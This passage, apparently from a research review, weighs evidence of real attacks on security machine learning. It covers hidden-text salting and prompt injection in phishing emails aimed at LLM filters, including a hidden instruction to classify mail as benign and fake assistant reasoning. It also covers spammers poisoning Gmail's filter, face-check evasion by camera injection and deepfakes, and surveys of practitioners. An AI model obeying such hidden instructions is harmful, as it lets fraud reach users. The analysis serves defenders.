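Email offers a simpler form of the same opportunity because a sender can include text that the filter reads but the recipient never sees. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible part with the names of reputable websites to make the message look legitimate. This happened some years before 2018, so the method predates filters built on large language models.

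Some senders hide text in messages to evade filters, a technique security companies now call hidden text salting. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, reported in January 2025 that senders were using it to stop filters from recognising brand names. Its later report, *Too salty to handle*, draws on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. Some senders insert invisible characters into words such as a bank's name. Others add paragraphs unrelated to the visible message and hide them with a tiny font or a matching background colour.

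There is evidence that hidden text affected a live system in one case. According to Cisco Talos, hidden French words in an English phishing email imitating the retailer Harbor Freight confused Microsoft's language detection. A filter that applies different rules to different languages could then apply the wrong ones. Talos does not say whether the email reached an inbox, so the language detection error did not necessarily cause the whole filter to fail.

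Cisco Talos also found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. The comparison covers about a month of emails for which customers had disputed or corrected the filter's verdict, and such emails are not typical of all mail. The count also includes harmless uses of the same formatting, such as newsletters with separate layouts for phones and computers.

Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) reports the largest measurement, made with a rule for finding emails that hid instructions to AI systems in a rare set of invisible characters. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches reached 2.37 million on 26 February, fell to almost nothing every weekend, and dropped sharply after 15 May.

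The sampled messages advertised business loans and contained no instructions. The sender had placed a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for those words would miss them. The character can also confuse a tokeniser, as a lookalike letter can.

Microsoft says it caught more than 99 per cent of the messages with layers that did not depend on noticing the characters, including checks on the sender's reputation and on links. If that rate held on the busiest day, those layers missed fewer than 24,000 of 2.37 million messages. Microsoft does not say how many of the missed messages other checks caught. The figure also does not show whether the characters fooled the models that read the text, because a message can fail a reputation check however well its wording is disguised.

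The campaign started before the sender adopted the trick and continued after the sender dropped it, which suggests that the trick was not essential. The characters may even have made the messages easier to catch, because legitimate mail rarely contains them except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the sender used, tested the trick and told Microsoft that the characters did not change its moderation system's verdicts.

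In the laboratory, hidden content almost completely defeated a phishing detector that used only the page's address and HTML. Microsoft's filter also checks who sent the message and from where, and it can take a picture of the message and extract the words from it. These extra checks probably explain much of the difference. However, the figure is Microsoft's own account of its product, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

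Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports another large count. Between April and mid-July 2026, the security company detected more than a million attacks from a campaign that used hidden text and promised gift cards and reward points. The count is a good indication of how popular hidden text has become, but it doesn't measure how many messages got through.

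### Instructions aimed at the filter

If a filter uses a language model, the sender can also tell it what verdict to return. Reports of this in real phishing begin in 2025. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing*, described a password-expiry scam that possibly contained hidden prompts for automated analysis tools. A clearer case followed within weeks. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer found a false Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, with hidden text that directly told a language model to classify the email as benign.

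How common this is depends on what counts as prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, use the term for any text meant to confuse an AI system. Most of what they see contains no instructions. One phishing email contained hidden small print from a real Adidas newsletter, and another contained a hidden passage from a romance novel. Researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus software in much the same way, by padding it with harmless material. Open instructions made up less than 1 per cent of the cases, but Bertiger and Wescott don't give the total, so the number could be a handful or several hundred.

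Sublime's filter caught both examples. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott says he saw "a few dozen" unique cases of the hidden-text tactic in a single week, but adds, "We did not see it work."

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), which Sublime published in June 2026, describes a less usual case of phishing emails with a fake link to a shared document. Far below the link was a block of text that resembled technical data from a web browser, followed by sentences in the voice of an AI assistant explaining how it treats such data. Scholten and Filar think the sender wanted the filter to treat these sentences as its own reasoning and miss the phishing link. They concede that part of the text might have served another purpose, such as identifying the phishing kit, or might have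 been left over from an AI assistant that helped write the email. Sublime's filter flagged these messages too.

There is good evidence that phishers now hide text in emails to influence language-model filters, but very little evidence that this gets the emails past them. A test would need to give the same filter the same email with and without the hidden text. Cisco Talos did something like this with GPT-4o mini, a small language model. A short hidden passage changed the model's reading of a phishing email's intent from "neutral" to "positive", and another changed "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". But Talos used only one email and a model with none of a real filter's other checks. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a live filter. The companies that report these emails would also struggle to find failures, because an email that completely fooled their product would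 look to them like ordinary mail.

### Spammers who tried to retrain Gmail

The clearest observation of poisoning also comes from Bursztein. Gmail lets users mark a message as "not spam", and Google uses these reports in training. Advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own spam as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and says Google saw such attempts regularly.

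He does not say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter. To limit the damage, he recommends capping how much any one user or internet address contributes to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of carefully checked examples before release. Much the same precautions would protect a phishing or fraud model.

On its research site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky says it considers poisoning far more dangerous to its anti-spam model than altered inputs, because the model is one component of a larger system and attackers cannot interact with it directly.

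Bursztein reports one other kind of poisoning from Google's experience besides skewing, in which people use false complaints to get legitimate content punished. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Neither kind involves a trigger. The spammers who used skewing were trying to shift the boundary between spam and legitimate mail in their favour, which would also have helped any other spammer with similar messages.

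None of these logs and measurements records a triggered backdoor in a live security classifier. This is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for blurred logos or hidden text, because an analyst can see those by looking, and none of these studies looked for backdoors. An operator could look for one by collecting the phishing emails that victims reported after the filter passed them, then searching for a harmless-looking string that is common in those emails and rare in the phishing the filter caught. Hidden text would make this search harder, because emails padded with newsletters and novels contain many irrelevant strings, and nearly all of them will be there to confuse the filter rather than to trigger a backdoor.

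## Case reports from identity checks and financial fraud

Criminal cases can show whether anyone lost money, which logs rarely do, because a prosecutor has to prove that a fraud took place and usually states the amount. The clearest cases in which a fraudster got past software involve identity checks rather than payment-fraud models.

A firm that opens accounts online must run KYC checks on people it never meets. The applicant typically photographs an identity document, then takes a selfie or a short video. Software tests whether the document looks genuine and whether the two faces match. Many checks add liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. An active test requires the applicant to blink or turn her head, while a passive one only examines the picture. A fraudster can hold a mask or a screen up to the camera (a presentation attack) or replace the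 live camera image with a prepared video (an injection attack).

### False tax invoices in Shanghai

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district said they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for a fraud that began in 2018. The fullest English account is the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used an app to make the faces in the photographs appear to nod, blink and open their mouths. One suspect said they then used a special phone whose camera never started during the check. The tax platform instead received the prepared video and accepted it as a live person, which allowed the group's shell company to issue false invoices to its clients.

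The group earned less than the invoices' face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). A company that buys a false invoice can claim an expense it never had, so it pays the seller only a fraction of the face value. If the group charged 2 per cent, for example, it would have taken in 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. The South China Morning Post wrote only of "millions of yuan".

Later accounts lost this distinction. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reported that the pair "allegedly netted" the full 500 million. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. According to its entry on the case, the two people collected $77 million. In a leaflet, MITRE (2023) described this as "losses of over $77 million". The loss to the Chinese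 state would be the tax that the clients avoided, which none of these accounts gives.

The division of labour is also less clear than in MITRE's version. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021) covers a press conference at which the Hongkou prosecutors described what is evidently the same case. In their account, the people who beat the face check enabled others to commit the invoice fraud. The people who beat the check also helped others get into apps for government services, security, payments and everyday purchases. This looks more like a business that sold access than a fraud by two people. Such businesses were cheap to hire. Biometric Update gives the price of beating a face check online as 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38.

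### Whether it was an adversarial attack

No account of the fraud mentions a gradient, a perturbation budget or any calculated change to the pixels. MITRE's leaflet nevertheless calls the fraud an adversarial attack, and AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under "Adversarial Example".

The term "adversarial example" can still be defended with the formal definition that Apruzzese and colleagues use. Let x be a still photograph of the victim and x′ the animated version. Both have the same true label, because the victim is not in front of the camera. If the check would have rejected the photograph but accepted the video, x′ is an adversarial example in the broad sense. MITRE classifies the decisive step as "Evade AI Model" in its breakdown of the Shanghai case, which is reproduced in Prompt Risk DB's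 *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*.

The face matcher, however, correctly decided that the face belonged to the victim. If the group had sent a genuine recording of the victim nodding and blinking through the same hijacked phone, no model could have found fault with the picture. The check would still have failed, because it assumed that the video came from the camera. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, examine this kind of check as a whole system, in which a trusted server verifies pictures taken by a phone that belongs to the attacker.

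"Evasion" seems the right word, since the group animated the photographs to satisfy the liveness test. "Adversarial example" fits only in the broad sense, and only if a still photograph would have failed, which nobody has reported. The choice of term affects what a defender does next, because adversarial training would not have addressed the hijacked camera.

### A man in a wig

The fraudster in the largest American case did not need AI. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities. The state relied on a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, he sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. His prison sentence also covered a second fraud involving government business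 loans.

The Justice Department says only that Jaklitsch "submitted false information to ID.me". According to MITRE's entry, he put photographs of himself in a wig on forged driving licences that carried his victims' details, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The trade publication FindBiometrics points out that the system matched the selfies correctly, because the face on each licence was his. The system failed by accepting forged licences and by not noticing that the same man, in a distinctive red wig, kept returning under different names.

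Detecting a repeat applicant like him is harder than matching a selfie to one document, because the software has to compare each selfie with every earlier one. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. With a million earlier applicants on file, each honest newcomer would produce about ten false matches. An operator could require a much closer resemblance, but then a wig and a beard might be enough to hide a real repeat applicant.

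ID.me eventually found him through its own investigation and referred him to the authorities. Frank on Fraud, a blog on financial crime, dates the start of the investigation to December 2020, when ID.me connected him with 78 claims. At least 68 of those had succeeded and brought him $900,000. If that date is right, the fraud continued for a year after the company first noticed it.

In this case, a real man sat in front of the camera and resembled the photograph, so neither the face matcher nor a liveness test would have made an error. This differs from the cases involving masks and deepfakes that Vassilev and colleagues cite in connection with ID.me. The error was in checking the licences, and if a model did the checking, the forgeries count as evasion in the broad sense.

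### A small theft and a price list

In a case involving much less money, a man convicted in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to pass a financial platform's face check. He got into 23 accounts, stole 15,996 yuan (roughly $2,200) and received a prison sentence of four and a half years. These details deserve some caution because they come from the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a machine-written summary in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents. The summary does not give the number of accounts he tried, so the check's failure rate can't be calculated.

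Other fraudsters have beaten face checks to open accounts rather than empty them. In *The Living Dead*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Wang (2023) mentions two young men who beat a local Chinese bank's face recognition in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. Wang also lists black-market prices: $5 for an identity document with good photographs, $300 for software and lessons in animating them, and $250 for a prepared phone. At those prices, 76 documents, the software and lessons, and one phone would cost $930, or about $12 per account. An attacker who can buy a working method for that much has little reason to hire someone to compute a perturbation.

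### ProKYC and the iProov exercise

In October 2024, Maor (2024) of the network-security company Cato Networks described in *ProKYC* a single tool, sold in the criminal underground, that forges an identity document, generates a video of the invented person and feeds it to the identity check as though it came from the camera. The tool is aimed at cryptocurrency exchanges, where criminals can use a verified account in a false name to launder money.

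Maor's main evidence is the seller's demonstration video. In it, the tool produces an Australian passport for a nonexistent person and a video of that person turning his head from side to side. After a few minutes, the exchange Bybit confirms the account. The generated video has flaws, including an odd eye and a glitch near the end. Maor thinks such flaws would tend to pass identity checks, because a stricter system would also turn away honest customers with slow internet connections.

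The demonstration doesn't include a success rate, and a seller has every reason to show only an attempt that worked. Maor says criminals have given the tool positive feedback, but he names no victim or loss. He quotes a figure of $5.3 billion for American losses to new-account fraud in 2023, but that covers every kind of new-account fraud, including accounts opened with only a stolen social security number.

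The other demonstration came from iProov, a company that sells face verification. Its test team attacked the identity check of a financial app, which iProov does not name. The team swapped a victim's face onto live video of a tester and sent the result to an ordinary phone, where another app substituted it for the camera's picture. According to iProov (2025), this got past the liveness test, and the tester authenticated himself under a false identity. MITRE created its entry on the test in November 2025 and classes it as an "Exercise". iProov announced the test in December.

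iProov describes the publication as independent validation. MITRE's entry is short, though, lists no references and attributes the demonstration to iProov's own team. iProov doesn't report how many attempts the team made, and it draws the conclusion that firms should choose suppliers whose products have passed a particular European test for injection attacks. The exercise is good evidence that one app had this weakness. It can't show how many others do.

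The table shows where each check went wrong, as far as the accounts allow.

| Case | Document | Face match | Liveness test | Source of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Not described | Correct, the face was the victim's | Passed an animated photograph | Prepared video accepted |
| ID.me | Forged licence accepted | Correct, the face was his own | Nothing to detect | No sign of tampering |
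| ProKYC demonstration | Forged passport accepted | Correct, both showed the same invented face | Passed a generated video | Prepared video accepted |
| iProov exercise | Not described | Accepted an imitation of a face | Passed a live face swap | Substituted video accepted |

In three of these four cases, the fraudster didn't need the face matcher to make a mistake. A great deal of academic work on adversarial examples is about causing such mistakes, for example with patterned glasses that make a network mistake one person for another.

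### What the tools can do

A single demonstration does not show how good such tools usually are. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 25 tools collected from darknet forums, Telegram channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Seventeen swap faces and eight inject video.

Only five of the face-swapping tools offered genuine real-time swapping, and three of those could present their output as a camera. Six reproduced facial expressions well, and two had special features for poor lighting. About eleven were meant for entertainment or social media. The researchers took all this from developers' claims on the tools' websites and in their documentation, without running the tools. The report's summary nevertheless says that some of the tools "already deliver" impersonation good enough to undermine KYC checks.

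The findings on injection tools draw on some testing, but the report gives no success rates. Three of the eight tools were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Half the tools required a phone or tablet with its security restrictions removed, which an app can often detect. Some tools got past checks run in a web browser, but they generally failed against modern checks built into an app, which can examine the device for tampering and time the applicant's responses.

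Timing was the most common difficulty. If a check requires three different movements out of nodding, shaking the head, blinking and opening the mouth, in random order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sequences, and a single prepared video like those in Shanghai would pass about 4 per cent of the time. Five attempts with fresh sequences would raise the chance to 19 per cent, so the operator also has to limit retries. An attacker with a real-time face swap can make the movements himself, but the software takes time to process each frame, and a check that measures reaction times may detect the delay.

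These results do not necessarily contradict iProov's success on an ordinary phone, because iProov does not say how the app it attacked was protected, and protection probably varies a great deal between firms. The World Economic Forum also warns that it covered only a small part of the market and that tools may have improved since.

Its main advice to suppliers of KYC checks is to verify that the video comes from the device's own camera. It also recommends unpredictable prompts and brief flashes of the screen, which change the light on a real face in ways a prepared video can't match. Checking the camera would have addressed the failure in Shanghai, but it would not have stopped Jaklitsch, who used a real camera and a real face.

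The report forecasts that injection attacks will increase over the following 12 to 15 months and cites figures from two suppliers in support. iProov recorded a rise of 783 per cent in 2024, and Jumio recorded a rise of 88 per cent in 2025. Neither percentage comes with a number of attacks, so a 783 per cent rise could be from 100 attacks to 883, or from 100,000 to 883,000. Suppliers can count only the attacks they detect, so part of any rise may come from better detection.

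### What incident databases count

ProKYC appears in at least three public databases. MITRE lists it as an "Incident", although the steps in its entry describe how a criminal *could* use the tool. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, bases its entry on Cato's report. The OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) classifies the tool as a cause of actual harm, based on press articles published two days after Maor's post. All three entries probably go back to the same seller's video, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

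MITRE also applies the word "Incident" to cases that few people would call successful crimes, so its incident count is not a count of crimes. One entry covers the altered logos that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a commercial phishing detector's logs. According to MITRE, the logos got past the component that matches brands, but other components flagged the pages. In another entry, researchers from a security firm found that they could access the source code and training data of the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

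Searching by keyword has the opposite fault of missing relevant cases. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", together at most half of one per cent of the collection. That is good evidence that such attacks rarely appeared in the press under those names, but journalists and prosecutors use other names. Neither term occurs in Maor's report on ProKYC or in the Justice Department's account of the ID.me fraud. The South China Morning Post's article on Shanghai contains "evasion" only in a sentence about tax evasion.

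### Claims without a case

Some publications state that criminals already use these attacks against banks' fraud models. Akamai, an internet-security company, writes that attackers are "operationalizing these techniques to bypass fraud detection and manipulate financial algorithms", but gives no bank, date or source. On the same page, Akamai calls evasion the most common attack of its kind "in the wild", but its example, a stop sign with a few altered pixels, comes from research on driverless cars.

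A 2024 review makes a similar unsourced claim, that attackers poisoned the data used to train a financial institution's fraud-detection system, without naming the institution or citing a case. The claim isn't absurd, since Paladini and colleagues produced this kind of poisoning in a simulation, but the simulation doesn't show that it happened at a real bank. Bursztein's account of spammers who tried to retrain Gmail's filter is much stronger evidence, because he names the system, the method and the months, and worked for Google, which saw the attempts.

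One case in MITRE's collection resembles poisoning, though it concerns malware. In 2020, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Somebody had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and had submitted them to VirusTotal, a platform where security companies share samples. Some variants received the family's label even though they could not run. Severi and colleagues' laboratory attack depends on this sort of open submission. Nobody has identified the sender or the motive, and MITRE doesn't report that any detector became worse as a result.

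Citigroup's *AI Deepfakes* (2025) estimates that nearly 5 per cent of fraud attempts in 2024 involved deepfakes, but that figure does not separate deepfakes aimed at people from those aimed at identity checks. Akamai likewise groups the two, interpreting a rise in recorded deepfake incidents, from 150 in all of 2024 to 179 in the first quarter of 2025, as a sign that criminals are turning to both.

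### Why silence is weak evidence

Banks have reasons not to publish these losses. Other criminals would learn that a method works, and the news might alarm customers and invite lawsuits. American banks report suspected fraud to the Treasury in confidential filings, and they are not allowed to reveal that a filing exists.

A bank often will not know that someone has attacked its fraud model. If a thief adjusts a stolen-card payment until the model accepts it, the bank later sees a customer's complaint and a payment with a low fraud score, just as it would after an ordinary fraud that the model missed. Identity checks are easier to investigate because the firm may still have the selfie and the document. ID.me, for example, could look back through its pictures and see the wigs. This may be one reason the known cases come from identity checks.

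According to 袁, the Chinese authorities punished the people who beat the Shanghai face check for infringing citizens' personal information. Jaklitsch faced American charges of wire fraud and identity theft. So neither conviction would appear in crime statistics as an attack on a machine-learning system.

A rough calculation shows how little the lack of public reports proves. Suppose a bank recognises one in five successful attacks on its fraud model, and one in ten of those it recognises becomes public. Each attack then has a 2 per cent chance of becoming known. The chance of hearing about none would be 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, if there had been 20 attacks, and about 2 per cent if there had been 200. On these invented figures, the lack of reports is evidence against such attacks being common, but hardly any evidence against there having been a few dozen.

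The second result also assumes that each attack has an independent chance of becoming public. If nearly all banks have the same policy of not disclosing attacks, 200 attacks could stay hidden almost as easily as 20. Regulators could learn more by requiring banks to record which control each fraudster got past and keep the input that got through.

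## What practitioners report and how they rank the threat

Researchers have questioned several hundred people who build or protect machine-learning systems. Most of the answers concern attacks the respondents fear rather than ones they have seen. A bank might mention an attack on its fraud model in an anonymous survey even if it kept the attack out of the news, but few of the respondents are known to work in banking.

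### What companies fear

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity companies and two banks, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one, they spoke to a developer of machine-learning models and to someone responsible for security. They asked which attack on a list would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six model extraction, four backdoors and only two adversarial examples. These counts are slightly unreliable, because the published votes add up to 29 although each of the 28 organisations was supposed to choose one attack.

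Apruzzese and colleagues summarise this as companies worrying mainly about poisoning, but the question was about damage, not likelihood. A company can reasonably fear a rare attack that ruins its whole model more than a common one that gets a single phishing page through. The famous case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016, may also have influenced the answers. A financial technology company in the study cited Tay as the reason for its concern, saying it feared making inappropriate recommendations to its customers, which has little to do with fraud.

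Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called attacks on machine-learning models "futuristic" and said he worried mainly about malware and spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person). Many analysts also wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning software had already been tested against these attacks, which partly explains the lack of concern.

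In a larger online survey, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners how likely their AI systems were to be attacked in the next 12 months. About half rated the likelihood low or very low, and 17 per cent rated it high or very high. The survey included a made-up attack, in which poisoned data causes a model to delete itself after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, though some were very concerned about it.

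The respondents' reasons for dismissing evasion mostly do not apply to fraud detection. Eleven said an attacker could not access their model's inputs, and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. But a phisher writes the page that the detector reads and profits if it passes. The 15 respondents who worked in IT security rated evasion and backdoors as more relevant than the others did. They are the group closest to the people who run phishing and malware detectors, though the sample is small.

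### Who has met an attack

Grosse and colleagues also asked whether respondents had ever seen someone circumvent an AI-based system at work. Twenty-four of the 139 (17 per cent) said yes, but most of the incidents they described were not clearly attacks on a model.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
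| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

None of the five people who described evasion or poisoning mentioned phishing, payment fraud or false identities. One wrote about job applicants who used spam to improve their chances. Two described driverless cars that misread images, and doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data at a partner company delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

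The answer most relevant to fraud came in reply to a different question. A respondent wrote that users post trial comments to find out what triggers the company's abuse and spam filters, then tell other users how to avoid them. This is feature extraction done by hand by attackers, but the respondent offered it as an example of membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

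For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies and found that many did not clearly separate attacks on models from ordinary hacking. One participant took "backdoor" to mean malicious software that his program might import. If he had ticked "backdoor" in a survey about attacks on models, his answer would have been misleading.

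One of the 15 interviewees, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen "plenty of cases" of intentional circumvention. He described common criminals committing semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps "in the AI or the processes", probably without knowing that researchers have a name for it, but he had not seen anyone take a systematic, scientific approach. His account fits the blurred logos and hidden text found in the logs of live systems, and it is the only direct report of fraud in these interviews and surveys. However, it comes from one unnamed person, who did not say how many cases he had seen or separate weaknesses in the AI from those in the procedures around it.

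### Why the counts may be wrong

Five of the 139 respondents is 3.6 per cent, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 1.5 and 8 per cent. The sample was also not random, because Grosse and colleagues found respondents through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. People who join such a community are probably more likely than most to notice an attack or to work somewhere that has suffered one.

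Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had no experience of the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. Their absence would push the count up. One person declined for reasons of confidentiality, and two multinational companies assessed the risk and refused to take part in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues. A large bank might well refuse for similar reasons, which would push the count down. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

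A bigger difficulty is that respondents can report only the attacks they noticed. Five per cent of companies would report an attack on a model if 5 per cent had suffered one and all of them had noticed, but also if 20 per cent had suffered one and only a quarter of them had noticed. In the interviews, seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. Another was not worried about people uploading malicious images because his company had "not observed that much yet", but that is reassuring only if the company would have recognised such an image.

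In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access to their companies' models and data. They found that all six of the most-studied kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model extraction, were possible at some companies. But they also found that researchers often assumed attackers could alter a larger share of the training data, or send more queries, than companies allowed.

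Models in practice also often used fewer features than models in research, which should weaken attacks that spread many tiny changes across the input. The attack that lowered the logit of a phishing detector with 1,000 features by 5 would lower it by only 0.25 if the detector had 50 features of the same average weight. The real difference is probably smaller, because a detector with few features tends to give each one more weight.

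### Gartner's forecast

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. If Gartner meant all cyberattacks, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, because practitioners were still dealing mostly with stolen passwords, malware and ordinary phishing. Nobody counts every cyberattack by technique, so the true figure is unknown, but nothing in the surveys or incident databases comes close to 30 per cent.

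The forecast is harder to dismiss if it meant 30 per cent of attacks on AI systems. Of the 24 people who had seen someone circumvent such a system, five, or 21 per cent, described evasion or poisoning. Leaving out the nine vague answers raises the share to 33 per cent. Also leaving out the two driverless-car errors, which may have been accidents, lowers it to 23 per cent. These numbers are too small to confirm or refute the forecast. Even if 30 per cent is right, the attacks could still be rare, because the total number of attacks on AI systems may be small.

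### Why some defenders put these attacks last

In July 2022, an employee of the security company Sophos wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the company's primary concern. Apruzzese and colleagues report the discussion that followed, in which Konstantin Berlin, the company's head of AI, described cybercrime as a business. He argued that the expense lies in building a tool that generates many different attacks with no common mark to expose them, rather than in computing an adversarial example. He saw no reason to prioritize this threat because many more-common attacks were already evading detection.

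His argument assumes that criminals choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers on both sides largely accept this assumption, and the alterations found in real phishing and spam support it.

Easier methods also have to be available, and for malware they clearly are. In a 2025 AI and ethics conference paper, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris point to ready-made "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents and get it past modern antivirus software. For bank fraud, the easier method is often to deceive the customer. Kaur (2026) argues in *Technology is reinventing fraud* that criminals mostly do this instead of defeating the bank's systems, though they may turn to the systems next. She works for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, so her article is a vendor's opinion, and the forecast suits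 Feedzai's business.

The first half of her claim makes sense from the fraudster's side. A customer who has been persuaded to send money uses her own phone, password and usual internet connection. Many of the features that a fraud model uses are therefore genuine, and the fraudster does not have to imitate them. But deceiving a person can also be a way of attacking the model. A scammer who tells his victim to split a payment into three, or to say that it is for building work, is changing the model's inputs through her.

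### When a robust model pays for itself

The remaining part of the argument is that the defence costs more than it saves. A robust model is one that an attacker cannot reliably fool, usually because its developers used adversarial training. Raff and colleagues compare its errors with those of an ordinary model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs, the two cost the same when

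cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. With an accuracy of 95 per cent and attacks making up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the general equation allows a loss of 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a borrower moves the borrowed money to a country that will not help recover it.

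Accuracy also gives missed frauds and false alarms equal weight. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank £500 and a false alarm costs £5. A robust model that stops 30 frauds that would have fooled the ordinary one saves £15,000, so it can raise up to 3,000 extra false alarms before the bank loses money. If it stops only one such fraud, it can raise no more than 100. Adversarial training increased false alarms in the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, so whether it is worth using depends heavily on the number of attacks, which the surveys cannot measure.

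Raff and colleagues suggest that companies estimate how common attacks are by carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If a bank investigated 3,000 randomly chosen payments and found no attacks, it could be about 95 per cent confident that attacks made up less than 0.1 per cent of payments. But if 100 of the bank's 100,000 payments were fraudulent, all fraud would make up only 0.1 per cent, so the bank would learn little from the sample about how many frauds involved attacks. It would probably learn more by examining frauds that the model passed and customers later reported.

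The extra computation for robust training matters less to a bank than Raff and colleagues imply. They say robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as standard training, which is a serious burden for a large image network. But a small fraud model that normally trains in a minute would take about 17 hours at 1,000 times the computation, which a bank could easily manage.

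Their conclusions are also more cautious than their title. They rate evasion by an attacker with little or partial knowledge as "realistic", and they consider a robust model important against realistic threats. They exempt banks and governments from their general advice because attackers stand to gain so much from them. In the documented cases they reviewed, they found robust methods most useful after a break-in had exposed the model or its data, or when customers ran the model on their own computers, as with Cylance's antivirus software.

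The researchers rate poisoning as "unrealistic" or "impractical", whereas the organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues put it first. The two rankings are compatible, because the first mostly concerns likelihood and the second damage. But the low rating rests on the researchers' own judgement. They looked for real cases of poisoning by outsiders and found none, although in 2018 Bursztein had already described several large attempts to retrain Gmail's filter. Poisoning may be unrealistic against a company that collects its own data, but spammers could easily try it against a filter that learned from users' reports.

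### Planning for better attackers

Researchers who favour stronger defences reply that a system should not depend on its attackers' ignorance, and that a security test should assume the worst case. This is a good reason to test a model against strong attacks, but a weaker reason to pay for the strongest defence immediately, since a bank can measure the worst case and still decide to start with weaknesses that are cheaper to fix.

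A very capable attacker may also not need to fool the model. Someone who knows everything about a bank's detector has probably broken into the bank, and could perhaps change a payment record directly. Raff and colleagues use this argument against preparing for white-box attacks. They add that in one set of experiments, attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time with full knowledge but at most 33 per cent of the time with imperfect knowledge. However, 33 successes would be enough for a phisher who can put up 100 pages cheaply.

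Raff and colleagues accept that the order of priorities will change. They write that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on models will eventually become the easiest way in. Their disagreement with the researchers who want robust models now is therefore mostly about timing and which companies should act first.

### What cheaper AI labour changes

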